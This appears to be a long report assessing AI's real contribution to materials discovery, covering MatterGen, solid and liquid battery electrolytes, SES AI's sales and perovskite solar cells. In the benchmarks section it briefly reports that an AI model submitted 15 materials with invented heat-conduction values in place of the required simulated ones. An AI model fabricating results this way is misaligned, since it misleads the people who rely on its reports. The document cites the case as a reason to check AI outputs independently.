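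Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft published the system in January 2025. To demonstrate it, they made one of the materials it proposed, TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium that was expected to strongly resist compression. The two metals were mixed at random in the sample, and the team reported the material as a disordered version of the predicted compound.

*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) showed that the sample made from MatterGen's proposal has the same structure as an oxide that chemists first reported in 1971. When the old structure is rotated by 90 degrees, it matches the supposedly new one to within measurement error. The older oxide has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, while MatterGen had proposed twice as much chromium as tantalum. The older oxide was in the reference list that Microsoft used to check whether proposals were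 new, and the training data contained three versions of it with the metals in fixed positions.

Juelsholt also refitted the X-ray data and estimated that tantalum made up 43 percent of the metal atoms, closer to the old compound's 50 percent than to the predicted 33 percent. Microsoft's fit had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Juelsholt's figure is uncertain because Microsoft's paper did not fully describe the X-ray instrument.

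The answer to the fourth question doesn't favor MatterGen either. The sample's bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, was 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the old compound.

In Microsoft's defense, nobody had reported that exact ratio of metals before, and a small change in composition can sometimes make a material much better. Zeni and colleagues had also acknowledged that mixed atoms were a problem for systems like theirs. But this change did not improve the property they were after, so the demonstration does not support the claim that MatterGen can find better materials. It also does not rule out that the method works, since one sample is too few to estimate a success rate. Apart from some iron oxides, Juelsholt could not match MatterGen's other published proposals to known compounds.

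### Why calculations produce false positives

Three of the causes are in the calculation itself. Standard DFT gives the energy of a crystal at absolute zero, but chemists make most inorganic materials at hundreds of degrees or more. Heat favors disorder, because atoms can be mixed in many more ways than they can be ordered. For two elements mixed evenly and completely at random, the advantage per atom on the shared positions is

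*kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (0.0862 meV per degree) and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At 1,000 degrees Celsius this comes to about 76 meV. If half of the atoms in a crystal are on shared positions, the advantage is 38 meV per atom over the whole crystal. An ordered arrangement must have an energy at least that much lower than the random one to survive, and many predicted arrangements do not.

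The second cause is that computer databases list only ordered crystals, because it is hard to put half an atom of iron and half an atom of cobalt in the same place in a calculation. About half of the entries in the main catalog of measured crystals have some mixing of this kind. So a search through ordered structures will keep finding "new" versions of compounds that chemists already know in mixed form.

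The third cause is errors in the calculated energies of competing compounds. Szymanski and colleagues never obtained La₅Mn₅O₁₆, one of their targets, and kept getting LaMnO₃ instead. The target had looked stable only because DFT underestimated the stability of LaMnO₃, which it calculates to be highly unstable even though chemists make it routinely.

Automated analysis of X-ray patterns can then miss these mistakes. Software that looks only for the target may accept a mixed version, and sometimes X-rays cannot distinguish the two. Iron and cobalt differ by one electron per atom, so in an aluminum-iron-cobalt alloy, ordering the iron and cobalt would add peaks at most 0.04 percent as high as the strongest peak. A chemist would need a different measurement to tell the ordered and mixed versions apart.

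Even after correctly predicting that a material is stable, researchers still need a recipe for making it. Only 30 percent of A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target, and a target's distance below the hull did not clearly predict whether the robots could make it. The robots failed to make 17 targets, 11 of them because of slow reactions. The researchers made two more targets by regrinding some of the failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Conversely, a search that kept only the most stable form of carbon would have missed diamond, which is less stable than graphite.

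*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to make 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so. The team melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the products. Eight compounds formed with an ordered structure, though two of these had a different structure from the most stable one predicted. Three of the eight were already known, including one that was in the main catalog of measured crystals although another database labeled it "theoretical." Ten targets formed mixed versions of the predicted crystal, 11 separated into several other compounds, and the remaining five gave another mixture or a pattern that the team couldn't identify.

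By the strictest standard, three of the 34 were new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. In the last two, five of every seven atoms are platinum, so they would have to be very useful to be worth the price.

Other tests have ranged from almost complete success to complete failure. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single well-understood chemical family, while Narayan and colleagues made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. Prein and colleagues made 7 of 16, but found six of those 7 in earlier literature. The success rate depends so much on which candidates people choose that no single figure applies to a list like GNoME's.

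Better selection seems to help a lot. Of the 34 compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues targeted, 11 passed three checks: a model gave them a low chance of mixing, one database placed them below the hull, and a learned potential predicted that their structures would be stable under small vibrations. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. This selection rule was tested on the same experiments that suggested it, so it will probably do less well on new compounds. But it needs no new DFT calculations, and developers could apply it to their lists before announcing them.

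### Benchmarks for finding materials

The word "discovery" in a benchmark's name usually refers to a calculation. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presented Matbench Discovery, which tests how well learned models predict which crystals DFT would find stable. At the end of October 2026, 93 percent of the crystals that the leaderboard's top model classified as stable were stable according to DFT. The model's average energy error was 17 meV per atom, so a crystal it places 10 meV per atom below the hull could easily be above it. False positives are therefore most common near the hull, where many candidates lie.

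According to Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*, the hull comes from DFT energies. A model with a perfect score would therefore reproduce DFT's answers, including its errors about mixed crystals. The high scores are good evidence that AI can replace slow calculations, but they are not direct evidence that anyone can make the predicted materials. Models that generate crystals have been harder to compare because developers lacked a common test. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025) was an attempt to provide one.

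Material Discovery Bench comes closer to answering the second question because it requires a recipe. Across more than 500 materials, the graders accepted only one recipe as plausible. It came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Discovered Materials is trying to make the material. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's recipes had critical flaws 81 percent of the time, and every recipe from the Chinese model Kimi K3 had at least one.

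The benchmark also shows why somebody has to repeat an AI system's calculations. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted 15 materials in a row with invented values for heat conduction, although the instructions asked for values from a simulation and warned that the grader would recompute them.

Newer models are already useful for checking claims. Di Gianluca and colleagues used several versions of Claude, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, to write analysis code, run X-ray fits under instruction and search the literature. If AI makes a thorough literature search easy, companies will have little excuse for presenting a compound known since 1971 as new. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI will produce real materials only when combined with deep chemical knowledge. The false positives described here support this view, though AI may also supply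 some of that knowledge.

### How far an announcement should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 percent chance, or odds of 5 to 95, of a Yes on the earlier question about selling 1 gigawatt of solar panels with an AI-proposed light absorber by the end of 2036. When an announcement arrives, the forecaster estimates how likely it would have been if the answer is going to be Yes, and how likely if it is going to be No. The forecaster then divides the first estimate by the second and multiplies the old odds by the result to get the new odds.

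For example, an outside laboratory might certify by 2030 that a solar cell with such a material beats commercial ones. If the forecaster thinks this has a 60 percent chance of happening if the answer is Yes and a 10 percent chance if it is No, the ratio is 6. Multiplying the original odds of 5 to 95 by 6 gives 30 to 95, or a 24 percent chance. The ratios below are illustrative judgments for announcements made by 2030, each applied separately to the original 5 percent.

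| Announcement | Ratio | 5 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A new list of stable candidates, or a record score at predicting stability | 1 | 5% |
| A robotic laboratory reports making candidates, identified only by automated X-ray analysis | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| An outside group confirms that a promising solar candidate is new and that somebody has made it | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| An outside test shows that it beats the existing option in a working cell | 6 | 24% |
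| Panels from a pilot line pass long aging tests | 20 | 51% |

Another long list should get a ratio of about 1, because companies will keep publishing such lists whether or not any of the materials reach the market, and the original 5 percent should already allow for that. The date of the announcement also matters. A certified record in 2034 would leave two years to build a factory and sell a gigawatt of panels, so it should raise this forecast much less than the same record in 2028.

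Waiting for outside chemists to respond is also worthwhile. Their published objections came about three months after the A-Lab paper, more than four months after GNoME and 15 months after MatterGen. A forecaster who raised an estimate in November 2023 on the claim that a robot had made 41 novel materials should have undone the increase by March 2024. The 2026 correction would justify raising a forecast of how many compounds robots can make, but not one of how many new materials they will find.

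## Batteries

At least one battery company already reports revenue from materials it says AI found. This revenue is small, and how soon it grows depends partly on which battery component AI improves.

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes that store lithium and an electrolyte, usually a liquid, that carries lithium ions between them. Researchers can try to improve the electrolyte, the electrodes, the charging method or the manufacturing process. Charging is the quickest to change, because a car company can send new charging rules to cars already on the road. The experiment described earlier, which compared 224 fast-charging methods in 16 days, used commercial cells, so its result reached the third milestone without a new material.

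The next useful battery advance from AI-assisted science will probably be in the liquid electrolyte. A new electrode takes longer because it changes the powder, the coating process and often the voltage of the cell. AI can help an existing production line by spotting defects, but a new manufacturing process needs new machines.

### Why an additive is faster than a new cell

An additive is a compound that makes up a few percent or less of the liquid electrolyte. When a cell first charges, some of the electrolyte breaks down and leaves a thin film on the electrodes. The film lets lithium ions through and slows further breakdown. A good additive makes the film more stable, so the cell lasts longer or works better in the cold. A factory can adopt a new additive by buying a different electrolyte, without replacing its coating and filling machines.

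One electrolyte plant can also supply many cell factories. Lewis (2026) reports in *A first-of-its-kind US factory could make grid batteries safer* that Anthro Energy's Kentucky plant could make enough electrolyte for up to 25 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year. Lewis mentions no role for AI.

A new liquid electrolyte still needs thorough testing. Research POP's *University of Tokyo and University of Maryland teams map electrolyte design* (2026) summarizes a review of how electrolytes work. An electrolyte's composition affects which substances react at the electrodes and contributes to films that keep changing as the battery operates, so one that carries ions unusually well can still wear the cell out.

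A solid-state cell requires far more changes. Many solid electrolytes react with moisture, so the factory needs extremely dry air, and the solid layers have to stay in close contact as the electrodes swell and shrink. The supply chain is also new. Factorial Energy, an American developer of these cells, formed a partnership with Mitsui Kinzoku in September. *Solid-state battery maker Factorial secures another big partnership* (Johnson, 2026) describes Mitsui Kinzoku as one of the few producers of sulfide electrolytes.

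SES AI, a Massachusetts company, has tried both routes. In 2021 it built a car-sized cell with a lithium-metal electrode. SES AI's *Letter to Our Shareholders Q4 2025* reports that the company has finished its development work for Honda and Hyundai and will convert its car-cell line in South Korea to make small cells for drones. Five years after the first large cell, the line had reached only the second of the three rounds of samples that car companies usually require. SES AI launched Molecular Universe, its AI system for finding electrolyte materials, in 2024, and some of the materials were in early commercial pilots by August 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the company also changed markets, but the difference in speed is what we would expect given the factory changes each route requires.

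### A solid electrolyte from 32.6 million candidates

The best-documented AI search for a battery material began at Microsoft and ended in a laboratory at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, started with known crystals and swapped in other elements of the same charge, which gave 32.6 million candidates. They then applied a series of filters, with the fastest calculations first:

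| Filter | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| A machine-learned potential predicts that the crystal is stable | 589,609 |
| It contains enough lithium and should block electrons | 8,795 |
| It should survive the voltages inside a battery | 583 |
| DFT confirms that it is stable, and simulated lithium moves through it quickly | 147 |
| It is soft and light, and avoids several scarce or costly elements | 23 |

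About 1,000 virtual machines finished the work in less than 80 hours. Of the 23 finalists, 18 had compositions that nobody had reported.

The laboratory tried to make three finalists and a predicted new form of a known compound. Three of the four attempts produced the same known form of lithium yttrium chloride. The fourth produced Na₂LiYCl₆, in which sodium replaces two of every three lithium atoms. Its X-ray pattern matched the prediction, and early measurements on single crystals supported the match.

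The new compound conducted ions poorly. Its calculated conductivity was 0.12 millisiemens per centimeter at 27 degrees Celsius, well below the 1 millisiemens or so that battery developers usually want. The measured value was only 0.0022 even at 100 degrees, where ions move much more easily. Extrapolating the measurements to 27 degrees gives a conductivity several thousand times lower than the calculated one.

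The energy barrier for ion movement could explain most of this gap. To pass the filter, a material needed a simulated barrier below about 0.4 electronvolts, but the sample's barrier was 0.6. At room temperature, an extra 0.2 electronvolts slows hopping by a factor of about 2,300. Tests cited by Creed and colleagues showed that machine-learned potentials often get such barriers wrong. The boundaries between grains in the pressed powder may also have slowed the ions.

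Chen and colleagues say the compound is more than a hundred times as conductive as its sodium-only parent, but the two conductivities they give differ by a factor of 37. They acknowledge that their voltage filter would have rejected most known solid electrolytes, including two of the most studied. Their search covered only crystals with perfectly ordered atoms, although many of the best lithium conductors are disordered.

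The project reached the second milestone, but battery tests were still to come when the paper appeared. It is good evidence that AI can narrow a huge list of candidates to a short one in days, but only weak evidence that the short list contains a better electrolyte. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) finds that the data problems and slow experiments described earlier still hold back the search for solid electrolytes.

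### What SES AI has sold

SES AI is a useful test of commercial claims because it has to report its finances. In October 2025 it announced a preliminary agreement for a joint venture with Hisun, a contract manufacturer of electrolytes, to supply materials found with Molecular Universe. According to a call transcript on Intrinsic Alpha, the idea for the venture began with a request to supply these materials. On the *Q3 2025 SES AI Corp Earnings Call* that November, the company said it expected commercial supply to begin in 2026.

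The year-end letter lists six discoveries that more than 40 customers were testing. It gives the purpose of each one, such as longer life for phone batteries or better performance in cold weather, but not the molecules or the size of the improvement. So outsiders can't check whether the materials are new or better than existing electrolytes.

SES AI's *Letter to Our Shareholders Q2 2026* (2026) reports that about half a dozen customers had completed a second phase of testing by August 2026. Some materials had entered early commercial pilots, and for the first time every product line, including materials, had brought in revenue. But the company still hoped to sign its first commercial supply agreement for these materials by year-end.

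The letter doesn't include revenue from the materials, but other figures set an upper limit. Total revenue for the first half of 2026 was $11.8 million. In S&P Global Market Intelligence's *SES AI Corporation FQ2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of the August call, chief executive Qichao Hu says more than 70 percent of revenue came from energy storage systems. These are mostly conventional batteries for homes and businesses. That leaves at most about $3.5 million for drone cells, software and materials together.

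Hisun's factories could make 150,000 tons a year, but SES AI's revenue suggests that it sold far less. If all of the $3.5 million had come from electrolyte at $5 per kilogram, SES AI would have sold 700 tons in six months, less than 1 percent of what Hisun could make in that time. The real share must be smaller, since some of the money came from drone cells and software.

In December, SES AI's *SES Signs Letter of Intent* (2026) announced plans to supply up to 2 million cells to a European distributor during 2027. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, and a letter of intent is usually not a firm order. The cells would count as an AI-assisted advance only if AI had contributed something important to them, such as the electrolyte.

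SES AI's battery-monitoring software may be closer to a useful advance than its new molecules are. The company trains the software on the batch of cells in each storage system. Hu told investors that it can monitor and balance different cells, which lets the company buy from several suppliers and pay less. That would make the software a control method that lowers costs in real use. But SES AI hasn't published a comparison of systems with and without the software, and cell prices may have fallen for other reasons.

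Drones are a sensible first market for a new battery, because buyers care a lot about weight and don't need the battery to last as long as one in a car. In Nam (2026), *SES AI eyes robotics boom with 'vibe research' tool for battery materials*, Hu also expects AI-found materials to be important for robots. A forecaster who assumes cars will come first could miss the earliest sales.

### The lifetime problem

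Batteries age in two ways. Cycle aging is wear from charging and discharging. The electrode particles swell, shrink and crack, and the films on them thicken and trap lithium. Calendar aging happens even when the battery is idle, and it is faster when the battery is hot or fully charged. Cars are parked most of the time, so a battery that survives thousands of laboratory cycles can still fail early in a hot climate.

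Engineers can speed up cycle tests by running them day and night. To speed up calendar aging, they store cells at high temperatures and estimate how long the same damage would take at normal temperatures. The estimate can be wrong if the heat causes reactions that would hardly occur at normal temperatures.

Car companies usually test a new cell in three rounds. The A samples show that the chemistry works, the B samples test a full-sized cell, and the C samples come from the equipment that will make the final product. The whole process typically takes three to five years. Changing the electrolyte of an approved cell usually takes less work, but the company still has to show that the new electrolyte doesn't shorten the cell's life.

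AI can shorten this process by predicting when a cell will wear out. The method in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025) predicted the cycle life of new designs with an average error of 7.2 percent. It used measurements from only the first 50 full cycles of about half the prototypes, and needed no completed lifetime tests of the new designs. The paper estimates that this would reduce a typical industrial evaluation from nearly four years to four weeks, and its electricity use from 8.5 megawatt-hours to 0.5.

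Four years is 208 weeks, so the acceleration factor is about 52. Suppose a car battery takes five years to qualify, with two years of cycle tests on successive prototypes, one year of calendar aging and two years of setting up production. If the stages follow one another and only the cycle tests run faster, the total is

2/52 + 1 + 2 = 3.04 years

That saves almost two years, or 39 percent, although the predictions remove 98 percent of the cycle testing. The car company might still insist on a full one-year cycle test of the final design, but that test could run during the calendar aging, so it wouldn't have to delay the launch.

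With an average error of 7.2 percent, the method is accurate enough to reject a design that will last half as long as its rival, but not to choose reliably between designs whose lifetimes differ by 3 percent. It predicts only cycle life, so it doesn't replace tests of calendar aging or safety.

Rare defects are harder to predict from a few prototypes. Suppose 1 cell in 10,000 fails early, and a car's battery pack needs all 200 of its cells to work. About 2 percent of the packs would fail early, which could mean an expensive recall. But a test of 100 cells would have a 99 percent chance of including no defective cell. Finding such defects requires testing many cells from the real production line, however good the lifetime model is.

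### Current targets

Most of the dated targets for solid-state batteries don't depend on AI. *China wants solid-state batteries in use by 2030* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Chinese battery maker CATL rates the technology only four out of nine. *Solid-state batteries have been just around the corner for decades* (Pasternack, 2026) describes two American companies, QuantumScape and Factorial, trying to mass-produce the cells in different ways. Another American company, Solid Power, is building a pilot line for solid electrolytes, and its schedule for the line is in *Solid Power reports a loss of $23.8 million during second quarter 2026* (AutoTechInsight, 2026).

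Berkeley Lab leads FORUM-AI, a four-year, $10 million research project. Its AI agents will propose materials, run simulations and send experiments to the robots at A-Lab. For instance, a researcher could ask for a battery material that survives a certain number of charges. The goal is a working research platform, and the project has not promised a product.

The table lists the milestone that each target would reach if the organization met it.

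| Who | Target | Date | Milestone | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid Power | Start up its electrolyte pilot line | Late 2026 | Part of the fourth; the material must also prove durable | None stated |
| SES AI | Sign a first supply agreement for AI-found materials | Second half of 2026 | Fourth, and the fifth once regular deliveries begin | Found the materials |
| SES AI | Make drone cells at a rate of 1 million a year | Late 2026 | Fifth, on a small scale | Unclear |
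| SES AI | Deliver up to 2 million cells to a European distributor | 2027 | Fifth, if the orders become firm | Unclear |
| Berkeley Lab | Finish an autonomous system for discovering materials | End of a four-year project | None; its first materials would reach the second | Central |
| SES AI | Molecular Universe powers most product development in energy storage | 2029–2031 | None | Central |
| China | First large-scale use of solid-state batteries | 2030 | Fifth | None stated |

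"At scale" can mean very different amounts of production. Hu describes drone-cell production in tens of megawatt-hours. Even 50 megawatt-hours is a twentieth of the 1 gigawatt-hour that the Manifold question on ceramic batteries required. SES AI could therefore meet all its production targets and still have little effect on the battery market.

### The best-supported claim

The strongest near-term claim is that AI can identify weak battery designs after weeks of cycling instead of years, at least when the new cells resemble earlier ones. The fast-charging experiment and the Discovery Learning results both support this with measurements on real cells. This speeds up the development of better batteries, but someone still has to design them.

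Several outside laboratories could test the claim fairly by taking cells with an unfamiliar chemistry, recording the AI's predictions after 50 cycles, and then running every cell until it wears out. If the predictions ranked the designs no better than a simple short test, the claim would hold only for familiar chemistries. The claim would also matter less if car companies kept requiring full-length tests before every design decision.

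The best-supported claim about new materials is that some customers will regularly buy modest amounts of an AI-found electrolyte by the end of 2027. SES AI already has pilot revenue, and its customers can use the liquid in existing factories. However, the evidence comes almost entirely from the company, and pilots often end without a larger order. The next useful check will be SES AI's results for the last quarter of 2026. A signed agreement with a named buyer and a minimum quantity would make the claim much stronger. If there is no such agreement by mid-2027, or if the pilot customers go back to their old electrolytes, a forecaster should no longer expect regular sales by the end of that year.

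## Solar cells

In solar cells, as in batteries, AI has so far been most useful for improving supporting materials. It has helped chemists find better molecules for one of the thin layers around the light-absorbing material, but people discovered every absorber now on sale without AI. A new layer can raise a cell's efficiency within months, but buyers also need panels that work outdoors for 25 years.

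### How the cells work

A silicon cell is a thin slice of crystal with different impurities on its two sides. Light knocks electrons loose and leaves behind gaps called holes, which move through the crystal like positive charges. The impurities create an electric field that drives electrons to one side and holes to the other, so a current flows when a wire connects the two sides.

Freeing an electron takes a minimum amount of energy, called the band gap, which differs from one material to another. Light with less energy than this passes through the material, and any energy above it turns into heat. These two losses limit a cell's efficiency, the share of sunlight's energy that it converts to electricity. The limit for a cell with one light-absorbing material is 33.7 percent, according to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026), and silicon's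 band gap lowers its limit to 29.4 percent.

A perovskite cell uses a much thinner film than a silicon cell, placed between a layer that carries away electrons and one that carries away holes. Chemists can adjust the band gap by changing the ingredients, for instance replacing some of the iodine with bromine. In a tandem, the perovskite sits on top of a silicon cell. The perovskite converts visible light with less waste than silicon would, and the silicon absorbs the near-infrared light that passes through. Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, calculates that adding a perovskite cell 500 nanometers thick raises the efficiency limit from 29.4 percent for silicon alone to 43.3 percent for the tandem.

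| | Best cell | Best large module | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 28.1% (140 cm²) | 26.4% (1.9 m²) | 29.4% |
| Perovskite | 28.0% (0.05 cm²) | 19.3% (0.72 m²) | 33.7% at most |
| Tandem | 35.5% | 29.4% (1.7 m²) | 43.3% |

Most of these records come from pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). The 35.5 percent tandem, made by the Chinese manufacturer LONGi, is more recent and appears in PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026). The perovskite record belongs to a cell about 2 millimeters across. Perovskite's efficiency drops almost nine percentage points between that cell and a large module, while silicon's drops less than two. It is hard to coat a large area with a film that thin without leaving flaws.

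### The price to beat

In June 2026 LONGi launched a silicon module that is 25.2 percent efficient. Silicon modules are also cheap. pv magazine's *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026) gives a benchmark price of $0.109 per watt for the most common Chinese type in late July. At that price, a square meter of a 25.2 percent efficient module would cost about $27.

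The silicon cells make up less than half of the module's price. OPIS's *China Module Forward Curve Flattens as Policies Lift 2027 Prices* puts finished cells at about $0.04 per watt in August. The module is about 30 percent of the cost of a solar installation, according to a BloombergNEF estimate in TaiyangNews' *Global Solar Market Faces Pressure; Long-Term Growth Intact*. The rest goes on things like land, frames, wiring and labor. These figures imply a total of about $0.36 per watt, so a new absorber that cost nothing would make the installation only about 11 percent cheaper.

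A new material therefore has to compete mainly by producing more power from the same area. *Trinasolar tandem module reaches record 907W power output* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports a full-area efficiency of 29.2 percent. If half of the non-module costs depend on area, replacing panels that are 25.2 percent efficient with this tandem would save about $0.017 per watt. A buyer could then pay up to $37 per square meter for the tandem, which leaves less than $10 per square meter to cover the perovskite, the extra machines and any panels that fail inspection.

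This assumes that both panels degrade at the same rate. Suppose the silicon panel loses 0.5 percent of its original output each year. Over 25 years, the tandem would produce about as much electricity as the silicon panel if it lost 1.5 percent a year, and 23 percent less if it lost 3 percent. Raising the tandem record from 35.2 to 35.5 percent adds less than 1 percent to output, so a credible measurement of the yearly loss is more useful to a forecaster than another record.

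### A search through a million molecules

The best-documented AI search for a solar material was for a better hole-transport layer, which carries holes out of the perovskite. In *Inverse design workflow discovers hole-transport materials tailored for perovskite solar cells*, Wu, Torresi and colleagues (2024) started with chemical building blocks that suppliers already sell. Each molecule has a central block between two identical outer blocks, so 1,132 central blocks and 850 outer ones give about 960,000 combinations.

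The team first made 101 molecules, chosen mainly for variety, and built 6 to 12 solar cells with each. They trained a statistical model to predict the cells' efficiency from the molecules' properties, many of which came from DFT. Using Bayesian optimization as a guide, they chose 24 more molecules, made and tested them, and updated the model. They then repeated the process with another 24.

Six of the first 24 molecules beat the commercial polymer the team used as its reference. None of the second 24 beat the best of the first in the standard test cell. But when the team adjusted the cell's other layers to suit its most promising molecules, one from the second round gave the highest efficiency, 26.2 percent (25.9 percent certified). A cell with one of the best existing molecules reached 24.6 percent.

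The gain of 1.6 percentage points is probably slightly overstated. The team made the control cell with the same recipe as the best cell, but had refined that recipe for its own molecules. Tuning the recipe as carefully for the older molecule might have narrowed the gap.

The winning cell kept at least 80 percent of its initial efficiency for more than 1,000 hours under light at 65 degrees Celsius, although the search optimized only efficiency. Wu and colleagues planned to include stability in the next search and possibly add cost, toxicity and recyclability later.

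The model's predictions were rough but good enough to pick promising batches. It explained about half of the variation in efficiency among molecules outside its training data, and about 30 percent when their building blocks were also absent from that data. The model also led to rules that a chemist can use without a computer. For example, requiring a triphenylamine group at the center of the molecule cuts the list of candidates from 960,000 to 5,800. Apart from the molecule's electronic properties, the purity of the sample mattered most, so some of the differences in efficiency came from how cleanly the laboratory had made the molecules.

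The new molecule reached the third milestone if the existing option is another perovskite cell. But for someone buying panels, the existing option is silicon, and the best silicon cells are still more efficient than the cell that uses the new molecule.

### Automated tuning

A later project gave more of the planning to a language model. In *From Literature to Lab* (2026), a model with specialist knowledge of perovskites identified the passivation layer, a coating that neutralizes defects, as the main obstacle to higher efficiency. Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization then adjusted a mixture of four compounds in the coating. The best cell's efficiency rose from 23.68 percent with the starting recipe to 25.23 percent in the second round and eventually to about 26 percent. Average efficiency also rose, so the gain wasn't limited to a single outlier.

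That is a gain of about 2.3 percentage points over the starting recipe, but a rival laboratory's best cell would have been a harder comparison, since many groups already make cells with around 26 percent efficiency. The result is better evidence that software can quickly bring an ordinary recipe up to a high standard than that it can outperform experts.

Researchers have also used self-driving laboratories to study perovskites, though not always for solar cells. Zhang and colleagues describe one that makes lead-free perovskite nanocrystals in liquid flowing through tiny channels, and another that chooses, makes and measures mixed perovskite crystals. Both laboratories reach the second milestone. Wu and colleagues cite earlier projects that came closer to a product, in which robots built complete cells and a model predicted their efficiency and stability from how they were made. Those projects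 tuned the manufacturing process or chose among commercial materials, so they could not propose a new molecule.

Models that predict degradation have fewer worn-out cells to learn from than battery models do. No perovskite panel has been outdoors for 25 years, so a model trained on 1,000-hour tests can learn which cells fail within weeks but has no examples of cells that fail in their twelfth year. For now, such models are most useful for rejecting bad recipes early.

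### Accelerated aging

As with batteries, engineers speed up aging with heat and other harsh conditions. If a single heat-driven reaction causes the damage, the speedup is

exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

where *E* is the energy barrier of the reaction, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the temperatures on the roof and in the test, measured from absolute zero. Take a panel that runs at 45 degrees Celsius in a place that gets the equivalent of 1,700 hours of full sun a year. The table gives the amount of outdoor use that 1,000 hours of full light at 65 degrees would represent.

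| Energy barrier (electronvolts) | Speedup | Outdoor equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 years |
| 0.6 | 3.7 | 2.1 years |
| 0.9 | 7.0 | 4.1 years |

A typical 25-year warranty allows a loss of at most about 20 percent. In Wu and colleagues' test, the cell took more than 1,000 hours to lose that much, so on these assumptions it would last at least one to four years. It could last much longer, but the test alone can't support a claim of 25 years. Tests of record cells are often even shorter. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) describes a perovskite-organic tandem that kept 90 percent of its efficiency after 625 hours (26 days) of continuous light.

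Perovskites also violate the formula's assumption of a single reaction. Light makes the iodine and bromine in the film drift apart, which lowers the voltage, and a test in the dark would miss this. Heat can change the crystal structure. In one of the most studied perovskites this happens at about 54 degrees, so a test at 65 degrees ages a different structure from the one on a cool roof. Some cells partly recover at night, while others wear out faster when light and dark alternate, so a test under constant light can be too harsh or too lenient.

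The solar industry developed its standard tests around the ways silicon panels fail. Solarbe Global's *Hanwha Qcells Achieves Milestone with Perovskite Silicon Tandem Solar Module* reports that a Qcells tandem module passed tests including 200 cycles of heating and cooling, 10 cycles of damp heat and freezing, 1,000 hours of damp heat, and exposure to 15 kilowatt-hours of ultraviolet light per square meter, about as much as a sunny site gets in two months. Fraunhofer FEP's *Milestone in Flexible Perovskite Solar Cells* reports that a protective coating kept cells stable for more than 2,000 hours at 85 degrees and 85 percent humidity. Damp-heat tests normally take place in the dark, so they mainly check the seal.

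These tests are good at finding panels that will fail early. A forecast about a "25-year perovskite panel" needs to specify whether it means a panel with a 25-year warranty or one that has lasted 25 years. A company can offer the warranty at any time, but nobody can confirm the lifetime until about 2050. The warranty is also worthless if the company disappears. BloombergNEF says the solar market is in an "unprecedented slump," and PV Tech reported in December that Golden Solar, an early maker of one advanced type of silicon cell, is becoming an AI computing business.

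A practical compromise is to forecast a panel's outdoor output after five years, as measured by an independent laboratory at several sites. A panel that has lost 10 percent by then has failed the economic test above, while one that has lost 2 percent deserves much more confidence.

### Tandems on the market

Perovskite tandems have moved beyond the laboratory. Fraunhofer ISE's *Perovskite-silicon solar cells meet matrix shingled interconnection* (2026) credits the British company Oxford PV with the first industrial production. Ojha's *Trina Solar secures commercial order for tandem perovskite solar PV modules* (2026) reports that Trinasolar, a Chinese manufacturer, won a commercial order for tandem modules in June 2026. Trinasolar expects tandems to be one of its three main technologies by 2030, according to its own account in AAP's *Gao Jifan at SNEC*.

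The largest dated plan here is a five-year agreement between the American company Caelux and India's GREW Solar (Ojha, 2026, *Caelux signs 4GW hybrid-tandem module deal with India's GREW*). It covers 4 gigawatts of modules, an average of 0.8 gigawatts a year, while the world installs several hundred gigawatts annually. Other companies are at an earlier stage. The US government is helping Tandem PV scale up (Willis, 2026, *Tandem PV nets DOE grant to accelerate perovskite technology roll-out*), and a French pilot line for tandem modules opened in November.

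PV Tech's *Qcells to invest US$100 million in perovskite-tandem pilot production line* describes Qcells' earlier plan to have a pilot line in South Korea running by late 2024 and to produce commercially viable cells by 2026. Perovskite-Info's *Qcells secures UL and IEC certifications for silicon-perovskite tandem technology* reports that Qcells has since become the first company to have a tandem certified under the main international reliability standard. According to Qcells, the certified modules came from a pilot line in Germany and used full-size cells and only mass-production processes. The company has roughly met the technical part of its plan, but the large factory is still an ambition, judging by Canary Media's *Qcells aims to build a giant factory for next-gen tandem solar*.

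Little of this progress can be credited to AI on present evidence. People found the perovskite absorber and designed the tandem before most of these AI tools existed. LONGi's record rose by 0.7 points in the seven months to June 2024, then by 0.9 points in the next 25 months, while AI improved greatly. Progress slows as a cell approaches its limit, so the slowdown doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, but there is no sign of sudden acceleration. Manufacturers may well use machine learning to tune their production lines, but to credit AI with part of the gain, they would need to publish a comparison with lines tuned in the usual way.

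### Judging a near-term claim

The safest claim is that AI can help a laboratory raise the efficiency of a perovskite cell by one or two percentage points with a few dozen well-chosen experiments. Wu and colleagues' certified result supports this claim. Other laboratories could test it by giving experts and software the same starting recipe and number of samples.

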